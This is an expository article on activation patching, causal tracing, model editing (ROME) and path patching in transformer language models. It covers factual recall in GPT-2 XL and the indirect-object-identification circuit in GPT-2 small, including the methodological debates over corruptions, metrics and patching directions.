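# Activation patching, path patching and automated circuit discovery in language models

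## What activation patching is, and how it was used to locate facts in GPT-2 XL

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes, and writes them into the network while it runs on a different input. If the output changes, that part of the network affects the output. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained networks compute. Its best-known early use was a 2022 attempt to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts.

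### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 XL, for example, splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". Like most large language models, GPT-2 XL is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of 48 layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which is a small feed-forward network. An attention head computes its output at each token from the vectors at that token and earlier ones, which moves information between positions. An MLP layer processes each token separately.

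Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it, and the running sum at each token is the residual stream:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at token i after layer l, a(i, l) is the total that layer's attention heads add to it, and m(i, l) is what the layer's MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

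An activation is the vector of numbers that a component outputs on an input. The component may be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron in an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer and token. Each component computes its output from the outputs of earlier ones, so one can draw the model as a graph that runs from the prompt to the prediction, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. Unlike in most systems scientists study, the experimenter can read every node and set it to any value.

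### Three runs

A basic patching experiment runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the experimenter stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a version of the prompt changed so that the behaviour disappears.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one chosen activation with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

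If the behaviour comes back in the patched run, the patched component carried information that matters for it.

Researchers intervene on activations to find causes, not just correlations. An older method trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property, such as the gender of a noun, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, it may be there by coincidence, without the model ever using it. A patched run differs from the corrupted run only in the one activation and what follows from it, so any difference in the output is an effect of that activation.

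The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating. To isolate the part that runs through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment. Nobody can find out that amount without treating the patient. Language models don't have this problem, because one can run the same model on the same prompt under as many conditions as one likes.

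Vig and colleagues applied the idea to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their worked example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". They treated attention heads similarly, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Such sparsity makes patching attractive, because a map of an effect spread evenly across every component would explain very little.

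### Causal tracing on the Space Needle prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this scheme to locate facts in GPT-2 XL. They called their version causal tracing. Others often call the paper ROME, after the editing method in its second half. The paper's running example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

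They make the corrupted input by damaging the subject's embeddings and leaving the text alone. To the embeddings of "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" they add random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" remain intact, so the input still specifies a request for a city but no longer says which building. The model will now probably give a wrong answer. In the patched run they keep the noise but restore one residual-stream vector to its clean value, for instance the vector at "le" after layer 15. Two differences then summarise the experiment:

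total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, patched run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much of that drop restoring one state reverses. For a close variant of the prompt, ending in "the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a clean probability of 0.923 and a corrupted one of 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Repeating the restoration at every token and every layer gives a grid of indirect effects, which Meng and colleagues plot as a heat map. The original prompt has seven tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so the grid has 336 cells.

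They did this for 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The heat maps had two bright regions. One was at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, which was expected because the model reads its prediction from there, so restoring that state must restore the answer. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, even though several more words follow the subject in the prompt.

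To find out what builds this early site, they restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately. At the last subject token the MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention reached only 1.6. At the end of the prompt attention mattered more. These figures are not directly comparable with the 8.7, because restoring the output of any one MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, and Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. (Later researchers re-tested causal tracing with other corruptions and with single layers, which the next section takes up.)

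Some names also departed from the average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", and the last token of either name hardly mattered. Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

### From a trace to a theory of storage

A clean state at an early layer might help because it already contains the fact, or because later components can use it to look the fact up. An additional experiment separates these possibilities. Meng and colleagues recorded what every MLP layer outputs at the subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean state at that token as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, so that no MLP layer could respond to the restored state. (This measures a path-specific effect, the subject of the section on path patching.)

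With the MLP layers frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their causal effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference. So a low-layer state seems to identify the Space Needle without yet containing "Seattle", and the middle MLP layers have to process it further. In higher layers, the residual stream already contains the result of that processing.

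From this they hypothesised that when the model reaches the last token of a subject, the middle MLP layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and add memorised properties of it to the residual stream. On this hypothesis, attention in the higher layers later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

Tracing measures activations, but the hypothesis is about weights, so Meng and colleagues tested it by changing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector entering W at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The new value v is found by gradient descent so that the model answers "Paris" when the MLP layer outputs v. ROME then adds a rank-one matrix (an outer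 product of two vectors) to W so that the new matrix maps k to v while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. If middle MLP layers store facts this way, the edited model should also answer "Paris" when the prompt is reworded, but it should not place other Seattle landmarks in Paris.

The edit mostly worked. Meng et al. tested it on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for the purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in almost every case on the original prompt and in 96.4% of cases on paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, it still favoured the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4%. They also tried the edit at different layers and tokens, and it generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where causal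 tracing had found the largest effect. They took this as confirmation that they understood where the model stores facts.

### Does the trace say where to edit?

Hase and colleagues noticed that this confirmation relied only on averages. The ROME paper had compared the layers where tracing effects are high on average with the layers where edits work well on average. If tracing locates a fact, the match should also hold for individual facts. An edit at layer 17 should work better on a fact that traces to layer 17 than on one that traces to layer 3.

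They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each layer, they restored a window of five MLP layers and measured the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability this recovered, at the token where it recovered the most. For many facts, the effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) edit GPT-J. They also ran ROME on each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

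At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, which is weak and in the opposite direction to the one expected. At most other layers it was close to zero. A regression that predicted edit success from the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably comes from that one layer. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored edits by paraphrases or by related subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also tried editing tasks closer to tracing: erasing a fact, strengthening it, reverting the answer to what the noised prompt yields, and making the model give the right answer on the noised prompt. Across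 these tasks and four editing methods, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left room for tracing to add more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer on the noised prompt, a task that most resembles tracing but has little practical use.

This refutes the seemingly obvious inference that if a fact traces to a layer, that layer is the one to edit. It also weakens the reverse inference, because if edits succeed at nearly every layer, a successful edit in the middle layers is only weak evidence that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

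This result does not refute the trace as a measurement, since restoring the state at "le" does bring "Seattle" back. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token. The result also partly fits the original hypothesis, which conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, but the success of edits far outside the middle is harder to reconcile with it.

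Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the objection to editing as evidence to a different behaviour and a different way of finding locations. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the supposed location of truthfulness. A standard, hand-designed edit worked much better on those heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edit, 16 random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness. Since editing any one of several unrelated heads was enough, none of them can be the place where the model stores truthfulness.

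The closest thing to a reply from the ROME researchers is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* by Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), whose last author also worked on the ROME paper. They cite the finding of Hase and colleagues as a reason to measure edits directly, and they tested ROME at every layer of Mamba-2.8b, a language model without attention heads or MLP layers. Edits worked over a wide range of early and middle layers, as Hase and colleagues would expect, but location still mattered somewhat. For two of the three weight matrices they edited, performance fell after about layer 43, near the depth at which patching showed the subject token losing its influence. The matrix that gave the best edits was also the one whose output had the stronger indirect effect at that token. These results support a coarse link between tracing and editing over regions of the model, but not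 a link for individual facts.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) also found the early MLP site at the last subject token, both in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 and in two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The layers where edits worked best only partly overlapped with the traced site, so they chose their edit layers by testing them. Tracing seems less reliable for identifying a specific layer, since the result can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that "The Space Needle is located in downtown" traces to layer 18 and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower traced to layers 12, 16 and 20.

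Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit, usually to pick a band of layers for a whole model. *Moir* (2026) selects its bands this way, although the causal tracing peak in Qwen3 moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning (training to follow requests). *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the frozen-MLP experiment on Gemma-2-2B and chooses layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLP layers and freezing attention differ most. It then tests eight candidate bands by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

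## Choosing the corrupted prompt, the metric and the direction of the patch

Causal tracing corrupts the prompt with noise, scores the result by the probability of the right answer, and patches clean activations into a corrupted run. Experimenters can make each of these choices differently, and doing so can change which components look important. Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, "Mary". GPT-2 small usually succeeds, and researchers already know a lot about which of its 144 attention heads it uses for the task (the next section describes them), so they can compare patching results with what they know.

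### Corrupting the prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared Gaussian noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps a key phrase for a similar one with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, using a window of five adjacent layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but this peak nearly vanished when they swapped the subject instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

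The IOI task offers a possible explanation. Some heads, the name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to a name and copy it into the prediction. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces another ordinary sentence, whose answer is "John", and the name movers attend to "John" just as they attended to "Mary" before. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered all of the lost performance after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed other inputs to the name movers. So a weak patching effect under noise may mean that the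 component matters little or that the noise broke something downstream of it.

Swapping can also give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times more strongly than noise did. Zhang and Nanda therefore do not call the results from noise illusory. They recommend swapping because it gives the model the kind of text it can normally handle, and noise only when no suitable swap exists. A scattered map can be a sign of a bad corruption. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", noise and swapping picked out mostly different heads, and the heads found by swapping agreed better with earlier, more detailed work on the task.

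The choice of swap also determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching into "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal components that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation reveal components that track the language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts will show no effect, however much the answer depends on it. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three name movers whenever they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, most combinations of corruption and metric revealed all three, but none revealed the S-inhibition heads. Both results are correct, but an experimenter who had tried only one corruption would have found half the circuit and had no sign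 that the rest was missing.

### Replacement values without a second prompt

When no matched prompt exists, the experimenter can ablate a component by overwriting its activation with a standard value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is not necessarily neutral. Other options are the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a randomly chosen prompt (resampling).

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any replacement can do damage both by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head whose output normally indicates that the repeated name is John might now indicate that it is Alice, which is worse than giving no information. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Like zeros, averages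 or random values, this constant gives the later layers no information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from those other replacements must come from spoofing.

They measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP layer on IOI, and compared the resulting rankings with those from a matched prompt in which new names replace the old ones:

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched prompt | Damage from optimal constant as a share of damage from this value (median) |
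|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation does not come from losing what the component computed. The optimal constant seems the best substitute when no matched prompt is available, although finding it requires a separate optimisation for each component.

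### Patching several layers at once

Zhang and Nanda also tested how restoring neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, affects the map. They compared the effect of patching neighbouring layers jointly with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. In the original setting, which corrupts the prompt with noise and measures probability, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed peak for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively.

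Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring several adjacent layers together can have a larger effect than restoring them one at a time. First, if only layer 15 is restored, layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output to it. Restoring both layers prevents this. Second, the layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, such as raising the right answer above its competitors. A large effect from a ten-layer window is therefore evidence about the ten layers jointly, and the layer at the centre may have no special role. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and widening the window only if the effects are too small to detect.

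### Choosing a metric

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". To compare prompts, researchers usually rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, which means the patch has restored three-quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

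Logits suit transformers because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and each addition moves the logits by a roughly fixed amount. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to an answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.2% to only about 1.5%. Using the logit difference between two answers also cancels anything that affects both equally, such as a head that makes every name more likely.

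A more serious flaw of probability as a metric is that it can miss heads that work against the right answer. Head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11) is one of two "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected, and head 11.10 scored only −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative name movers. Logit difference detected both in each experiment.

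The metric also affects where patching locates factual recall. With noise corruption, Zhang and Nanda found that the total MLP effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times when they measured logit difference. The last subject token therefore stands out in causal tracing partly because the metric is probability.

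Logit difference can mislead too. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. It measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens is from the clean one, and the patching effect is how much the patch reduces that distance. This suits behaviours with many acceptable answers, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is usually too coarse for exploration, since a head can supply a third of the evidence for an answer without changing the top prediction. Once the model has run, calculating several metrics takes almost no extra compute, and where they disagree, Heimersheim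 and Nanda trust logit difference most.

### Denoising and noising

Causal tracing and the experiments of Zhang and Nanda use denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see which patches disrupt the model's behavior. Despite its name, it need not involve random noise.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose a later component C produces the right answer only if heads A and B both have their clean values. Denoising either head alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. An experimenter who only denoises will find C and miss both heads. If C instead needs only one of the two heads, denoising either one restores the answer. Noising either one does nothing because the other still has its clean value, so an experimenter who only noises will miss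 both heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A sufficient activation may still depend on earlier components. For example, a small circuit might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but only because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Likewise, "necessary" means that the behaviour fails when the component takes its value from this particular corrupted prompt, not that the model could never produce the behaviour without the component. A head that normally contributes most to the behaviour can also appear unnecessary if a backup head compensates for it.

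In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the asymmetry to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections with both noising and denoising, then classed those found only under noising as AND, those found only under denoising as OR, and those found under both as additive. On IOI, OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, and AND connections typically came from heads with different functions, as one would expect of successive steps. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, or additive ones end up in the wrong class.

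Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that the AND/OR picture is a special case. Noising measures a component's effect while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and denoising measures it while the rest processes the corrupted one. They call the gap an interaction:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, either head in the AND example has an interaction of 1 − 0 = 1, and either head in the OR example has 0 − 1 = −1. In a real model the interaction can be any size, and it tends to grow with the difference between the two prompts. On IOI prompts with the names swapped, patching in the two directions gave almost the same ranking of heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three new names the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium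 to 0.15.

Each direction gave low ranks to some heads that the other ranked highly. Head 9.9, a name mover, ranked first under denoising (an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference) but twelfth under noising (0.294). Four backup heads fell from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Noising put all nine heads that help detect the repeated name in the top 26, while denoising put only one of them there. Using similar prompts makes the directions agree but does not solve the problem, because with swapped names noising also drops some of those nine heads.

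The sign of an interaction does not identify its cause either. Those four backup heads have negative interactions, which suggests an OR with the name movers, but ablating the name movers changed the effect of three of them by at most 0.02, so those three were not standing in for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could establish this only by ablating heads together.

### Patching a direction inside an activation

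A model may encode a feature, such as which name came first, as a direction in an activation that runs across many neurons. To patch only that direction, the experimenter measures how far each run's activation extends along it and changes the activation by the difference. For a direction v of length one,

patched = original + (p_source − p_original) v

where p_source and p_original are the projections of the two activations onto v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output through a direction that carried no information in either run.

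Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the output depends only on y. In the clean run x is 1, in the corrupted run x is −1, and y is 0 in both. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, since x doesn't affect the output and y is the same in both runs. But patching along the diagonal (1, 1) turns the corrupted activation (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the difference in x between the runs has produced a change in y.

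This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look in layer 8 for the direction that encodes the order of the names in IOI. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched. Patching the direction it found removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP layer increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and still had an effect of 127.5% in a similar test. They also argued that rank-one edits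 can work in the same way as the MLP patch, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, include some of the developers of DAS, and they reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test condemns genuine directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second value plus the third. The third value plainly carries the signal. Yet if one removes the part of its direction that the output ignores, what remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along it keeps only 20% of the effect. That figure comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length. With a direction of length one, as the patching formula requires, the full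 effect returns. (The same happens with the illusory direction, so the test cannot separate the two in this network.)

Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that several components share the signal, so three with such an effect could together reverse the prediction. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, so the direction may learn only to return the other prompt's answer. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. The dispute is partly about what to call the phenomenon, since neither side concludes that the layer 8 MLP supplies the name order. Patching the whole component as well is an easy safeguard.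 If a direction has a large effect and the component that contains it has none, the direction needs further evidence.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) later showed that several other common interventions also produce activations unlike any that arise naturally. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such activations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text.

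Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often that happens by planting such pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off shows which successful patches relied on them. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove individual neurons to abnormal values, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the pathways. Measuring the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying these false successes. Forcing later neurons back into their natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

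Among unmodified models, the range test flagged almost no successes as false in GPT-2 and Pythia (at most 0.8%), but it flagged about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a subject–verb agreement task. In that experiment, Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. The test can miss pathways that keep every neuron in its normal range, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule out false successes.

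## Tracing connections between components with path patching

Patching a component changes the input of every later component that reads it. If the answer changes, something downstream uses the component's output, but the experiment does not show what. A small network illustrates the problem:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x, with f0(x) = 2x and f1(x) = x²

Here f0 and f1 stand for two layers, and the sums stand for the residual stream. On input 1, f0 outputs 2, f1 receives 2 + 1 = 3 and outputs 9, and the final output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. On the counterfactual input 0, f0 outputs 0. An experimenter can write this 0 into the run on input 1 in several places:

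| Where the patch replaces f0's output | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1² + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| Only on its way into f1 | 1² + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Only on its direct route to the output | 3² + 0 + 1 | 10 |

Ordinary activation patching gives the top row, a drop of 10. The other rows show that 8 of this drop runs through f1 and 2 goes straight to the output. Path patching replaces a component's output only along chosen routes, as in those rows. Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLP layers was an early case, since freezing the layers blocked every route through them.

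The two effects add up to 10 only because the last step is a sum. f1 also takes x as a direct input, and replacing x with 0 on that route alone lowers the output by 5. Replacing both of f1's inputs lowers the output by 9, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 8 and 5. When routes meet in a nonlinear component, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect.

### One sender and its receivers

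*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. The goal was to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces the behaviour. Each experiment has one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers.

A receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head compares the query at the current token with the keys at that token and earlier ones, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. The values determine what it copies from those tokens.

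The original prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence, and the new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Prepare a third run, on the original prompt. Set the sender to its value from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its value from the original prompt.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLP layers and layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors that components read) recompute as usual.
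4. Record the value that each receiver would take in this run.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, setting the receivers to the recorded values and computing everything else normally.

The change in logit difference in the last run measures the importance of the route. The sender has its original value in that run, so the patched change can reach the output only through the receivers. Freezing the other heads in the third run stops the change from reaching the receivers through an intermediate head. It does not block routes through MLP layers, so a "direct" effect can include processing by MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

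### From the logits back to the names

GPT-2 small assigns a higher logit to the correct name than to the repeated name, by 3.56 on average, across 100,000 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues started from this output and worked backwards through the model.

Only a few heads had a large effect when the final residual stream was the receiver. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, called the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching either negative name mover, 10.7 or 11.10, raised it. Path patching shows that components are connected but not what information passes between them, so the researchers tested separately whether the three name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits.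 The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Their values needed little explanation, since these heads copy whatever they attend to. The key at "Mary" cannot reflect the repetition of "John", because the model computes it before reaching the second "John". That left the queries at the last token. Path patching with these queries as receivers picked out four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four routes together moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

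An S-inhibition head could be passing on which name to avoid, or where that name stands. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched the four heads' outputs from prompts that changed one or both. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name's position. T is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it refers to an unrelated name and −1 if it refers to the other name. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal.

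The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so information about the first one must already have reached that token. Path patching into their values found four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after it. These are induction heads, which normally continue repeated text. After "A B … A", they attend to B and make the model more likely to predict it next. Induction heads need earlier heads that record, at each token, which token came before. Path patching into the induction heads' keys found two of these earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns.

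| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Pass on the same position by way of the next token |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
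| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The table follows the preprint, which counts 26 heads; the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28. The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally in all its tests. They still matter, since the model scores the wrong name higher on average when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.

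### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out the three they knew of by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating the path patching after the knockout showed that other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues kept eight of them, using a cutoff that they call arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, and the rest are more varied. Both negative name movers also did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that not all eight seem to be true backups.

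Other models also compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the direct effect of each head in Pythia-1B with the change in the logits when that head was ablated. For many heads in later layers, the components that followed compensated for only part of the lost effect.

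Path patching from a head to the logits prevents the other heads from compensating, because they are frozen. This allowed Wang and colleagues to find the name movers.

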